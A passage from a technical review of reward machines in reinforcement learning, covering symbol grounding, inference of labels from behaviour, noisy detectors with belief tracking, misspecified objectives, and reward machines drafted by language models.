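| Zones, with a zone to avoid | Like training | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

The agent that had to learn the symbols performed almost as well as the one that already knew them. Pannacci and colleagues also tested the grounding directly by comparing the classifier's output with the true symbols. In the grid environment, the classifier converged within a million steps, or 5% of the training run. In the zone environment, its accuracy exceeded 95%, even in the avoidance tasks. No agent learned to perform those tasks, including the one that knew the symbols, so the difficulty lay in learning the policy.

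In these tests, each symbol referred to the agent's location, and exactly one symbol was true at a time. Pannacci and colleagues leave noisy observations, and symbols that don't depend on the agent's location, to future work.

### Inferring labels and machine from behaviour

An observer may have neither the specification nor the rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* addresses this case by extending Shehab and colleagues' method, which assumes known labels. The learner has the same knowledge of the environment and the expert's policy as in that method, but it has to infer the label of every state as well as the machine's transitions.

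As before, two sequences of cells must lead to different nodes if the expert acts differently after them in the same cell. The satisfiability solver now has extra variables for the labels, where L_pk is true if cell k has label p. It combines these with the transition matrix B_p for each label:

M_k = (B₁ ∧ L₁ₖ) ∨ (B₂ ∧ L₂ₖ) ∨ …

Since each cell has exactly one label, M_k is the transition matrix for the label the solver gives cell k. Multiplying these matrices along a sequence of cells gives the node where the sequence ends.

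In the four-room patrol task, with the label of one cell fixed, there are 4¹⁵ ways to label the other 15 cells and 4¹⁶ ways to fill in the machine's transitions, which gives about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ candidate combinations. In the paper's other task, pick-and-drop, a warehouse robot repeatedly goes to a pickup point and then a drop-off point while avoiding a four-cell danger zone.

| Task | Longest sequence of cells used | Candidates left |
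|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-drop | 3 | Over 150,000 |
| Pick-and-drop | 9 | 12 |
| Patrol | 6 | 1,152 |
| Patrol | 9 | 36 |

The 36 patrol solutions are the same machine with the same grouping of cells, and differ only in numbering. There are six ways to number the three nodes other than the starting one, and six ways to number the three labels that are not fixed. Many of the 1,152 earlier candidates also differed only in numbering. If each had 36 versions, only 32 distinct candidates were left at depth 6. The 12 pick-and-drop solutions also differ only in numbering.

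The solver can recover the rooms because entering any cell of room A at the right time changes what the expert does next. It again recovered every room when the patrol test was repeated with rooms shaped like Tetris pieces. The method doesn't assume that cells with the same label are next to each other or look alike.

It relies on labels having different effects on the machine. Suppose that breaking a decoration gives the agent a small penalty but doesn't change the node. The solver's constraints concern only nodes, so they can't distinguish a decoration from an empty cell. A spare label causes a similar problem. If the solver may use five labels for the patrol task, the fifth can duplicate the transitions of room B's label, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide that room's four cells between the two. The paper notes that the method can run with only an upper bound on the number of labels,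 but the result of 36 solutions depends on using the true number.

### Choosing which sequences to compare

The paper's active version, which compares only pairs of sequences that divide a sample of the remaining candidates about evenly, scores each pair by

min(number of candidates that send both sequences to the same node, number that send them to different nodes).

With 100 sampled candidates, a pair that divides them 50 to 50 scores 50, and one that divides them 90 to 10 scores 10.

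In the pick-and-drop task, the program started at depth 3, where it kept 10,000 of the more than 150,000 candidates. With samples of 100, all 15 trials reached the 12 renamings by depth 12. Samples of 50 needed a depth of 18. When the program chose pairs at random, it found no useful constraints even at depth 20.

In the patrol task, this selection reduced the number of stored constraints from 414 million to 292,000. The run took 3,545 seconds in total: 2,350 for the initial solution at depth 6, 1,128 for the search for good pairs, and about 67 for solving for the new constraints. Further time savings would therefore have to come mainly from a starting point that is faster to compute or a faster search for pairs.

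The method still needs exact action probabilities and a small, discrete environment. The paper describes the work as a foundational step and suggests estimating the probabilities from demonstrations, as Shehab and colleagues did for the case where the labels are known.

### What the recovered groups leave open

A solution "up to renaming" is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same building. The agent can patrol the four groups of cells in the right order without knowing that they are called rooms A to D.

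A person who wants to give the agent a new instruction needs to know which word names which group of cells. Once the groups are known, labeling one cell in each of three rooms is enough to label all 16 cells, because the remaining group must be the fourth room.

However, several words may describe the same group. The paper suggests that a label could stand for a property such as being cold or for a landmark such as a coffee machine. If the four cells of room B are the only cold ones and the only ones with mail, the expert's behaviour is consistent with both a patrol of cold places and a mail round. The difference matters in a building where the mail room is warm. The specifications in the coffee corridor had the same ambiguity, but here it is in the meaning of a single symbol.

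The recovered labelling function also can't be used in a new building, because it only lists a label for each known cell and contains no information about what a pickup point looks like. The paper proposes learning labels from perception instead, possibly with pretrained models. The classifiers trained by Umili and colleagues and by Pannacci and colleagues take images as input, and the latter worked in layouts it had never seen. Both groups could attach words to images because they had the specification, with its words, from the start.

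### Labelling a small set of examples

A few labelled images can identify the meanings of symbols when a specification's structure doesn't determine them. In the pickaxe task, one labelled image each of the pickaxe, the lava, the gem and an empty cell would reduce the 24 maps to the correct one, if the network treats all images of the same thing alike.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) rely entirely on labels. They first train a classifier on a fixed set of trajectories in which every step is labelled with the propositions that are true at that step. A person can then give the agent any reward machine over those propositions. The agent uses the classifier to track the current node of the machine and calculate its own rewards, and learns the task by trial and error from those rewards alone.

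A robot that moves at random might never lift a box, so it would never see a reward to learn from. The program therefore also learns from the labelled data how close each state is to making each proposition true or false. For five propositions, this takes only ten value functions, which it combines to estimate the value of being in state s and node n:

V(s, n) ≈ max [V_φ(s) × (r + γv(n′))].

The maximum is over the transitions out of n. Each transition has a condition φ and a reward r, and leads to a next node n′ with a rough value v(n′). V_φ(s) measures how quickly the agent can satisfy φ. The program takes the larger value for conditions joined by "or" and the smaller value for conditions joined by "and".

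These estimates can be badly wrong. If a red object and a triangle are both nearby, the estimate for "red and triangle" is high even if there is no red triangle. But the program uses the estimates only as potentials for reward shaping, so errors can slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

Li and colleagues tested this in an 8 by 8 grid of coloured shapes and with a simulated robot arm that could open drawers and lift boxes. The labelled data were 5,000 random walks of 100 steps in the grid and 350 runs in which a person controlled the arm. The table compares the trained agent's average return with the returns in the labelled data.

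| Task | Average in the data | Best run in the data | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 0.04 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same sequence, as often as possible | 0.04 | 3 | 5.36 |
| All six objects, red before blue before green | 0.00 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Red, blue, then green, avoiding triangles | −0.84 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hold up the red box for as long as possible | 41.7 | 736 | 1,538 |
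| Find the green box and lift it | 0.22 | 1 | 0.61 |

The agent also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no labelled run involved more than one box. Methods that learned whole tasks from the same data, without breaking them down into propositions, almost always failed. Without the shaping, the agent learned none of the robot-arm tasks.

This approach needs far more labelling than the methods that learn symbols from rewards. Li and colleagues used a hand-written function to label half a million steps in the grid data, though they say people could provide the labels instead. In return, the words have their intended meaning from the start, and the agent needs no reward signal for new tasks.

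That independence also means that nothing corrects the agent if it misunderstands a task. One comparison method learned to predict the reward for each whole task directly. With the robot arm, its agent earned high predicted rewards but almost none under the true labels. Li and colleagues' agent avoided this in their tests, but they warn that ambiguity in the propositions could still lead to unintended behaviour. The grid data contained both red triangles and red circles, so the classifier could learn that "red" refers to a colour. If every red object and no other object had been a triangle, a classifier that detected triangles could have fitted the "red" labels just as well.

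## What happens when symbols are detected unreliably?

A detector that has learned the intended meaning of "coffee" will still make mistakes on individual steps, and in a reward machine those mistakes can affect later rewards. If the detector misses the coffee, a proper delivery earns nothing. If it reports coffee in an empty hallway, the machine moves to Carrying and has no transition back, so the agent gets a reward for reaching the office empty-handed. With an ordinary single-step reward, the same errors would affect only the steps on which they occur.

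### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task requires five events, and the detector catches each one 95% of the time. If the misses are independent, it catches all five in 0.95⁵ = 77% of runs. With ten events, the figure falls to 60%.

A false alarm can occur at any step, so long runs are a problem even for tasks that involve few events. If the detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

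The events that matter to a task are usually rare, so a report of one is less likely to be correct than the sensor's accuracy suggests. Parac and colleagues give an example with two coffee machines on the 108-cell office grid and a sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Over 10,800 steps spread evenly across the grid, the agent is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the sensor detects 198 of these. It also gives 106 false alarms on the other 10,600 steps, so only 198 of its 304 reports of coffee, or 65%, are correct. For the single office cell, the same calculation gives 48%.

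### Tracking a probability for each node

The agent can't be sure which node the machine is in, but it can keep a set of probabilities, one for each node, called a belief. After each step, it updates the belief in the same way as the neural reward machines of the previous section, by moving each node's probability along its transitions in proportion to the probability of each label.

In Parac and colleagues' example, the agent steps left from (4, 6) and the coffee sensor fires. The belief was almost entirely on Start, so it becomes 0.35 for Start and 0.65 for Carrying. Suppose the agent then walks to the office and the office sensor fires, which gives "office" a probability of 0.48. The next update is:

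- Start keeps its 0.35, because reaching the office without coffee changes nothing.
- Carrying falls to 0.65 × 0.52 = 0.34.
- Done rises to 0.65 × 0.48 = 0.31.

The agent has completed the delivery and both sensors have worked, yet the belief gives only a 31% chance that the delivery is complete. The low figure comes partly from assuming that the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, which puts it at the coffee machine in only 2 of every 108 steps. An agent that has learned to head for the machine is there far more often.

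A policy can take the belief as an input alongside the environment state and learn to act differently when the node is uncertain, for example by going back for a second coffee. Rewards can also depend on the belief. In Parac and colleagues' method, the reward for a step is the rise in the probability of success minus the rise in the probability of failure, so the last update above gives a reward of 0.31.

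### Repeated readings of the same thing

The update treats each label as new evidence that an event has occurred. Parac and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays at the coffee machine by pushing against a wall and gets the same reading each time. The probability of Carrying rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

That probability is too high if the sensor always gives the same output in that cell, because the later readings add no information and the probability should stay at 0.65. It is too low if the sensor errs independently on each step, because three detections in one cell are then very strong evidence of a real coffee machine, and the probability should be above 99.99%. Parac and colleagues report that the incorrect update had little practical effect in their experiments.

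Treating repeated detections as independent had a large effect in experiments in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In one of them, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. Suppose the robot gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold. Digging there twice doesn't improve its chances of getting gold, because every dig in that cell gives the same result. An update that treats the digs as independent nevertheless raises the probability that the robot has gold to 1 − 0.7² = 51% after two digs and 83% after five. The trained robot dug repeatedly in the same places before going to the depot.

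In the other two environments in the table, the agent can observe only part of the situation. In one, a car must fetch a package and return home without running a red light, but its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when reversing. In the other, a robot must make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen.

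Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the node. The first uses the most likely label at each step and keeps a single node. The second is the independent update. The third accounts for how labels at different times depend on each other.

| Environment | Most likely label | Independent update | Dependence modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs in one cell of pyrite, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different places |
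| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |

The kitchen robot stays outside because the independent update counts the one-in-three chance that a chore is already done again on every step. After ten steps in the hall, it estimates a 98% chance that each chore is done and a 95% chance that all three are, although the true chance for all three is 4%. The simplest method does well here by luck. It labels each chore as undone because that is more likely, so the robot goes in to look.

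The same rule fails at the traffic light. The light is red less than half the time, so when a car reverses through the intersection, the most likely label is that it hasn't run a red light. Li and colleagues trained the agents on true rewards, which include a penalty for running the light, but the penalty arrives only when the car gets home. Until then, the tracked node doesn't indicate a violation.

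Modelling the dependence was easy in the mining task, where the program updates the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. This doesn't work when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees the same image twice. For the other environments, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict the node directly from the whole history of observations. Agents that used this network learned about as quickly and as well as agents that were given the true node.

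They also prove that when the agent can't observe the full state, the other two methods can be wrong even with the best possible estimates of the labels. In the coffee example, suppose the agent can't tell whether the coffee machine has filled its cup, so its belief is split evenly between Start and Carrying. It then sees that the cup is empty. All the probability should return to Start, but the independent update can't move any of it out of Carrying, because the reward machine has no transition from Carrying to Start.

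Li and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 runs per environment in which the true node was known at every step, so training requires a correct labelling function. The network also predicts the nodes of only one machine, so a new task needs a new network, whereas a detector for "coffee" can be used with any machine that uses the word. If a transition is very rare in the training runs, the network may never learn to recognize it.

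### Learning the machine from noisy traces

If the agent also has to learn the reward machine, labelling errors can make the data contradictory. Suppose the detector misses the coffee on a successful run, so the trace contains only "office". On another run, the agent visits the office without coffee and the task remains unfinished. The two traces are identical but have different outcomes, so no machine fits both.

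Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, allows the reward machine to leave some traces unexplained. For each run, the method takes the probability of every proposition at every step and samples ten traces in which each proposition is either true or false. If "coffee" has probability 0.8 and "office" is certain at a given step, about eight of the ten samples will contain both at that step, and about two will contain only "office".

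An inductive logic programming system, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples, then looks for the machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus a penalty for each example it gets wrong. The penalty is higher for traces that occur often, so the system can ignore the two misleading samples but not the other eight. It also gives more weight to examples with rare outcomes. Without this adjustment, the first machines learned only to avoid decorations, because random exploration produces many more broken decorations than deliveries.

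The agent trains on the current machine while the program gathers more traces. A single odd run is no longer a reason to revise the machine, so the program averages the error over several runs. The method assumes that the agent always knows whether a run ended in success, in failure or unfinished. If the final belief gave this outcome a probability of p, the error for the run is −ln p. The program learns a new machine when the average error since the last attempt exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical p below 55%. It keeps the new machine only if it scores better than the old one.

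As the policy improves, it follows fewer routes, so the program receives fewer kinds of trace. Prob-IRM therefore adds artificial examples generated from the current machine and gives them a quarter of the normal weight. In one of the harder tasks, these examples made learning much faster.

The tests used the office grid, with new random maps, and a continuous environment in which the agent is a ball that must touch other moving balls in a given colour order. Parac and colleagues describe the noise by the share of detections that are correct, and tested 100%, 90% and 80%. The 80% level is less severe than it sounds, because with two coffee machines in 108 cells it corresponds to a sensor that is right on 99.5% of steps. But that sensor would still give at least one false alarm in about 90% of runs that lasted the full 500 steps.

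In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task that requires both coffee and mail, where both of those sensors were noisy. The table compares Prob-IRM with the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which assumes correct labels, and with a recurrent network without a reward machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that assumes correct labels | Recurrent network |
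|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Solves it at all noise levels | Solves it only without noise | Never solves it consistently |
| Coffee and mail | Solves it at all noise levels | Solves it only without noise | Fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D | Solves it at 100% and 90%, less reliable at 80% | Solves it only without noise | Fails |
| Red, green, blue in order | Solves it at all noise levels | Much worse with noise | Learns much more slowly |
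| Red before green, blue at any time | Solves it at all noise levels | Much worse with noise | Learns more slowly but solves it |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solves it at all noise levels | Fails even without noise | Fails |

In the last row, the older method failed even without noise because Parac and colleagues collected many runs at once before relearning, which made the search too large to finish in time.

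Prob-IRM usually ended up performing about as well as an agent given a correct handwritten machine, though it took longer because it had to learn the machine first. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, it did better than the agent with the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine can go straight from Start to Done if "coffee" and "office" hold on the same step, so each step of a long run added a little probability to Done. The program ends a run once the probabilities of success and failure add up to at least one half, so these small additions sometimes ended runs too early. The learned machine built up this probability more slowly.

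With all sensors at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three locations, worse on four and very badly on five. This is consistent with errors accumulating, since a sampled trace keeps all the true events with a probability of 0.8³ = 51% for three locations but only 0.8⁵ = 33% for five. The search for machines also took up more of the training time. For the four-location task, its average share rose from 0.2% without noise to 27% at the 80% level.

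Leaving traces unexplained also removes the guarantee that the learner will eventually settle on a correct machine. Parac and colleagues construct a task, "visit A or B", in which the learner switches forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, because adding a second transition always incurs a larger penalty than ignoring the examples it would explain. They consider this endless switching unlikely in practice because each switch requires exponentially more runs than the last.

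### Labels from a vision-language model

Li and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o, without extra training, labelled images of the traffic-light environment nearly as well as a classifier trained for the purpose. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained language model to write the propositions and the reward machine from a description of the task, and a pretrained vision-language model to label the images. The same open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, does both jobs.

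In 120 attempts, ten for each of 12 tasks, the model wrote a machine equivalent to an expert's 114 times. The other six were malformed, for example because one label led to two different nodes. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were right. This accuracy depended on asking the model for a separate small machine for each independent part of the task and having a program combine them. When the model had to write one large machine, only 87 of the 120 were right.

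The labels were less dependable. On an 8 by 8 grid of coloured shapes, 99.6% were correct. In a 3D room where the agent picks up boxes and balls, the model detected 97% of pickups with few false positives. The table shows its performance on images of a robot arm with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube.

| Proposition | Share of images where it is true | Correct labels | True cases detected | Reports that are correct |
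|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 52% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Window unlocked | 55% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Cube in drawer | 17% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Drawer open | 32% | 75% | 90% | 56% |
| Window open | 36% | 59% | 40% | 43% |

A detector that always answered "no" to "window open" would be right 64% of the time, compared with 59% for the model. By these figures, the model reports an open window in about 40% of the images where the window is fully open and 30% of those where it isn't, so a report is almost no evidence that the window is open.

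Parac, Ardon and colleagues compensate for this with a belief update that uses each label's true-positive and false-positive rates, along with knowledge of which situations are possible. They estimate the rates by comparing the model's labels with correct ones on a sample of runs. On the grid, every object has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is suspicious. In their example, the task is to reach a red object, and the detector catches 90% of true cases and gives false alarms 5% of the time. The chance that the task is complete is 6% if the detector reports "red" alone, and 84% if it reports both "red" and "circle". For the robot, the machine has extra nodes that record whether the drawer and window are unlocked, because neither can open while locked.

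The next table shows success rates for the four robot tasks. Each policy learned from a fixed set of recorded runs, with rewards computed from the model's labels. The last column uses correct labels instead.

| Task | Most likely label | Independent update | Informed update | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
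| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer and open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The informed update did as well with unreliable labels as with correct ones on three of the four tasks, even though two of these require opening the window. Some of the gain may come from the extra nodes, since the machines in the first two columns didn't have them. The update did worse on the fourth task, closing and locking everything, but the labels were not the only cause. With the same labels, a different learning algorithm raised the success rate on that task from 53% to 92%, but it did worse on the two cube tasks.

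In the grid and the 3D room, where the labels were good, all the methods performed about as well as they did with correct labels. Across all 12 tasks, the machine-based policies did better than policies that imitated the recorded runs or that relied on the vision-language model to judge the task as a whole. The best of these alternatives reached 73% on opening the drawer and window, and none exceeded 44% on any other task.

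These success rates don't reflect errors in writing the specification. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained policies using propositions, machines and background knowledge written by experts, and tested the language model's versions separately.

### Random errors

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also took correct labels on the grid and flipped each one with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The task was to visit all six objects, red before blue and blue before green. The results show how far belief tracking can help when its assumptions hold. The second column shows how often a method that trusted every label ended up at the wrong node.

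| Chance of flipping each label | Runs with a wrong node | Success, most likely label | Success, independent update | Success, informed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

A label error rate of 2% corrupted nearly half the runs. The independent update did worse than trusting every label, because it spread the belief over so many nodes that the policy could not learn from it. In a second task, with objects to avoid, the independent update did better than trusting every label at the two higher error rates. It succeeded in 75% of runs against 70% at a flip rate of 2%, and in 59% against 42% at 5%. The informed update did best on both tasks whenever there was noise.

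The informed update is more sensitive to overestimates of the error rate than to underestimates. With a true flip rate of 5%, assuming half that rate gave 54% success, about the same as assuming the correct rate. Assuming twice the rate gave 0%, because the belief again became too spread out to learn from. At a true rate of 2%, doubling the assumed rate lowered success by only two percentage points.

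### Consistent errors

Two coffee detectors on the office grid could look equally accurate when tested on steps spread evenly over the grid, with each giving false alarms on about 1% of steps. One makes its errors at random, while the other always reports coffee in one particular empty cell and is otherwise perfect.

Random and systematic labelling errors have very different effects on a trained agent. No policy can rely on a random false alarm occurring at a particular step. But if rewards are computed from the labels, and a cell consistently mislabelled as the coffee machine is closer than the real one, the best policy is to walk through that cell on every run. Training then turns a 1% error rate into an error on every delivery, and the problem doesn't show up in the rewards.

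Belief tracking doesn't solve this, because each repetition of a consistent error counts as further evidence. In Parac, Ardon and colleagues' example, the agent assigns an 84% probability to the task being complete after a false report of a red circle. If the detector makes the same mistake on the next image, the probability rises to about 97%, assuming the same background knowledge applies after completion. Measuring the error rates helps only if the sample contains the situation that causes the error. If no tea machine appears in the labelled runs, the measured false-alarm rate for "coffee" may be 1%, even though the detector responds to every tea machine it sees. The agent would then pursue tea, highly confident that it was coffee. Like a reasoning shortcut, such an error can fit all the designer's data.

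*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2024 work, compared two kinds of error in the mining task. In one test, the estimated chance of gold was somewhat wrong in every cell. In the other, a single worthless cell had a high estimate. The method that acts on the most likely label coped well with small errors everywhere, because rounding to "gold" or "no gold" removed them. It failed whenever an error was large enough to put even one cell on the wrong side of 50%. The 2024 version shows why one cell is enough. The method wrongly labelled a cell with a 60% estimate as gold, and the robot typically went there to dig.

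Li and colleagues also report that, with the independent update, the robot usually exploited errors in its estimates by digging repeatedly in one place. Updating the belief only on the first dig in each cell made the robot much more robust. This stopped the double counting but did not correct the estimates. A robot that digs in several cells succeeds because the estimates are wrong for only some of them. If the detector mistook all pyrite for gold, the robot would have no reason to keep looking.

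These agents exploited their detectors even though they trained on true rewards. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained policies on rewards computed from labels, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit detector errors. Their success rates show that exploitation was not widespread in their tests, but their procedure would have hidden some cases. They tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported results for the best-performing version, which favours versions that don't exploit the labels.

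A policy can also learn to avoid situations where its detector is unreliable. In another of Li and colleagues' 2024 environments, a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour, and the detector is least certain when the car is at the edge of the range that counts as touching. All three tracking methods led to good policies in this environment because the car learned to drive closer. It could learn this from the true rewards, since stopping at the edge sometimes earned nothing.

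None of these experiments tests a detector outside the surroundings it was built for. In the traffic-light and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues kept retraining the detectors on images from the agent's own runs to rule out this kind of change, but the failures in the earlier table still occurred. Parac, Ardon and colleagues used the same ten layouts for training and testing in both the grid and the 3D room. Their near-perfect labels on the grid are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform with new shapes or different lighting.

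Even if the environment stays the same, a trained agent visits different places from those in the runs used to measure the detector's accuracy. If the agent has learned to go to a mislabelled cell, checking a sample of its own runs against correct labels would reveal the error quickly, because the agent would pass through that cell on almost every run.

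## What if the specification cannot express, or does not say, what was meant?

Even a perfect detector detects only the propositions in its vocabulary. If the intended objective depends on anything else, or needs more memory than the learner allows, it lies outside the hypothesis class, and the learner may become very confident in a wrong objective. A designer can also misspecify an objective that the class can express, for instance by requiring one way of doing a task when there are several.

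### A full cup with no word for it

Suppose the task is to bring a full cup of coffee to the office. The coffee machine takes three steps to fill a cup, counting the step on which the agent arrives. The vocabulary has "coffee", which means the agent is at the machine, and "office", but nothing for "the cup is full". The demonstrator moves left to the machine, waits there for two more steps and walks to the office, which produces the trace ⟨{}, {coffee}, {coffee}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}⟩.

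The right formula, F (full ∧ F office), can't be written in this vocabulary. A learner that compares the demonstrator with chance, like the 2017 method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, might consider only "true", "reach the office" and "coffee, then office". With the chance rates used earlier (1, 0.5 and 0.1), ten such demonstrations give "coffee, then office" a probability of more than 99.9999%. That figure only compares the three candidates with each other, so it can be high even when all three are wrong.

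A learner like Chou and colleagues', which assumes an efficient demonstrator, is more likely to notice the wait. The demonstrator took six steps, and four would have satisfied "coffee, then office". If the learner assumes that the demonstrator takes at most 25% more steps than necessary, it rejects that formula and looks for one that explains the wait. If its language can refer to the next step, "three steps in a row at the coffee machine, then the office" fits. So does the shorter formula "at the office after exactly six steps", which leaves out coffee.

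| Objective | Cup delivered, original machine | Cup delivered, machine that takes five steps |
|---|---|---|
| "Full cup, then office" (intended) | Full | Full |
| "Coffee, then office" | One third full | One fifth full |
| "Three steps at the machine, then office" | Full | Three fifths full |
| "At the office after exactly six steps" | Possibly none | Possibly none |

Observed rewards can reveal that a specification misses what was meant. Suppose the machine takes three steps to fill a cup on 80% of runs and five on the rest. An agent that always waits for three steps produces the same trace of labels every time but earns the reward on only 80% of runs. No ordinary reward machine over these labels fits both outcomes, so an exact learner such as Xu and colleagues' will fail to find one. A learner that tolerates noise may still find one. With a noise bound of 0.5, Corazza and colleagues' method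 would accept a mean reward of 0.5 for the delivery and treat the half-empty cups as random variation.

Someone who notices that the demonstrations left out a requirement can add it as a rule. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) had a person remotely control a robot to pour from a cup, and then add the rule "don't tip the cup until you are close to the bowl". They argue that some rules are simple to state but would take an enormous number of demonstrations to convey. Adding this rule still requires a vocabulary that can express "close to the bowl".

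### Specifications stricter than the task

A designer who has one plan in mind may write that plan down as if it were the task. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a grid world where an agent can build an iron bridge by taking wood and iron to a factory, or a rope bridge by taking wood and grass to a toolshed.

A sequential plan fixes the order of every step, such as "wood, iron, factory". A partial-order plan fixes only the orderings that matter, so the agent may collect the wood and iron in either order before going to the factory. Most planning programs return one plan. If building either of two bridges would meet the goal, a reward machine built from a plan for one bridge rules out the other. Varricchione and colleagues compute every partial-order plan for the goal and build a single "maximally permissive" machine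 that accepts all of them. This machine gives −1 for each step the agent takes until it reaches the goal, so the best policy is the fastest one.

The table uses made-up distances from one starting point. "Wood, iron" takes 50 steps, "iron, wood" 55, "wood, grass" 30 and "grass, wood" 40.

| Machine built from | Fewest steps it allows |
|---|---|
| The sequence "wood, iron, factory" | 50 |
| The iron bridge, in either order | 50 |
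| The sequence "grass, wood, toolshed" | 40 |
| The rope bridge, in either order | 30 |
| All plans | 30 |

Their theorem states that for every starting state s,

v_all(s) ≥ v_partial(s) ≥ v_sequence(s),

where v is the expected return of the best policy under each machine. The proof is short. Any policy that one plan permits is also available under a machine that permits more plans, so extra plans can't make the best policy worse. The second inequality needs the sequence to be one of the orders that the partial-order plan allows, as the proof assumes. In the table, "grass, wood, toolshed" is faster than the iron bridge in either order.

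By a second theorem, the permissive machine leads to the fastest possible behaviour overall when the planning vocabulary is "adequate", meaning that a fastest policy passes through the steps of some plan the vocabulary can describe. If the vocabulary has no proposition for having grass, the planner never finds the rope bridge. It finds only the iron bridge, so the agent takes 50 steps instead of 30.

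In the experiments, agents trained for 10 million steps on each of ten maps for three tasks: build a bridge, collect gold, and collect either gold or a gem. Those with the permissive machine earned higher rewards than those with single-plan machines on all three. In one example from the third task, the agent with the permissive machine went for the gem and finished in 60 steps, as did the agent whose machine prescribed getting the gem. An agent whose machine prescribed a rope bridge to the gold took 63, and one whose machine prescribed an iron bridge never learned to finish. The comparison of rewards pools all the single-plan agents, including those whose plan suited the map badly, so it doesn't show that the permissive machine beats a well-chosen plan.

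The agent took longer to learn with the permissive machine, especially in the task with the most plans. One likely reason is the machine's size. Each node records the sequence of situations so far, not just what the agent has now. If the task is to collect five items in any order, this construction gives 207 nodes, but 32 are enough if the machine records only which items the agent has. Varricchione and colleagues note that the number of plans can grow exponentially, and suggest using a varied sample of plans instead of all of them.

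### Machines written by language models

Designers can also describe the task in words and have a language model write the specification. In *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote a reward machine, the Python code for its labelling function, and a short instruction for each node. A second model critiqued each draft, and a person could intervene. Agents trained with these machines solved long tasks on which agents without them made almost no progress, including mining a diamond in a game like Minecraft.

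The corrections that people made show how the drafts went wrong. GPT-4o wrote machines for six groups of tasks, and three of them needed help:

- In a task with a locked door, the machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up.
- In a corridor with several rooms, it gave too few intermediate rewards for the agent to learn from.
- With a robot arm, the events were right but the reward values were not. The arm learned to grasp the object without carrying it to its destination, until a person rescaled the rewards.

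The robot arm's problem concerned a quantity, which propositions and transitions don't settle. A yes-or-no formula has the same difficulty with trade-offs. Suppose one route delivers the coffee in ten minutes with a 1% chance of spilling it, and another takes four minutes with a 3% chance. An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying "deliver without spilling" takes the slow route, however urgent the coffee is. A reward machine can penalize both time and spills, but someone has to choose the size of each penalty, as with any other reward function. Innes and Ramamoorthy's method minimizes the distance from the demonstration plus η times the degree of violation, and the designer has to choose η because the formula doesn't specify it.

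The published machines contain further mistakes. One task requires the agent to open two doors in turn and then pick up a ball. The machine gives a reward of 0.3 for entering the last room and 1 for picking up the ball, but both transitions lead to the final node. The agent normally has to enter the room first, so the machine finishes early and never gives the reward of 1. It needs another node for "in the room, without the ball". The agent also received the environment's own reward for completing the task, which may explain why it learned the task anyway.

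The machine for the robot arm has a different fault. Approaching the object earns 0.2, grasping it earns 0.4, and letting go loses 0.4 and returns the machine to its first node. An arm that keeps grasping and dropping the object therefore gains 0.2 each time. Castanver and colleagues argue that their machines preserve the best policy as long as no cycle has a positive total. They state that all their machines meet this condition, but this one does not.

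In a larger test, several open-weight models wrote machines and labelling code for 1,000 tasks, and another language model judged whether the results were correct. Larger models produced correct results more reliably, and one model was better at writing machines than at writing labelling code. Nobody corrected any of the 1,000 by hand. The judge may miss the same things as the models it judges, so this is weaker evidence than the formal comparison with an expert's machine that Parac, Ardon and colleagues used. That comparison also can't detect a requirement that the expert forgot too.

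### Objectives that no amount of data can guarantee

Some formulas express exactly what the designer means, but no learning algorithm can guarantee satisfying them. Jothimurugan and colleagues gave "eventually reach the goal" as an example. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) establishes exactly which LTL formulas have this problem.

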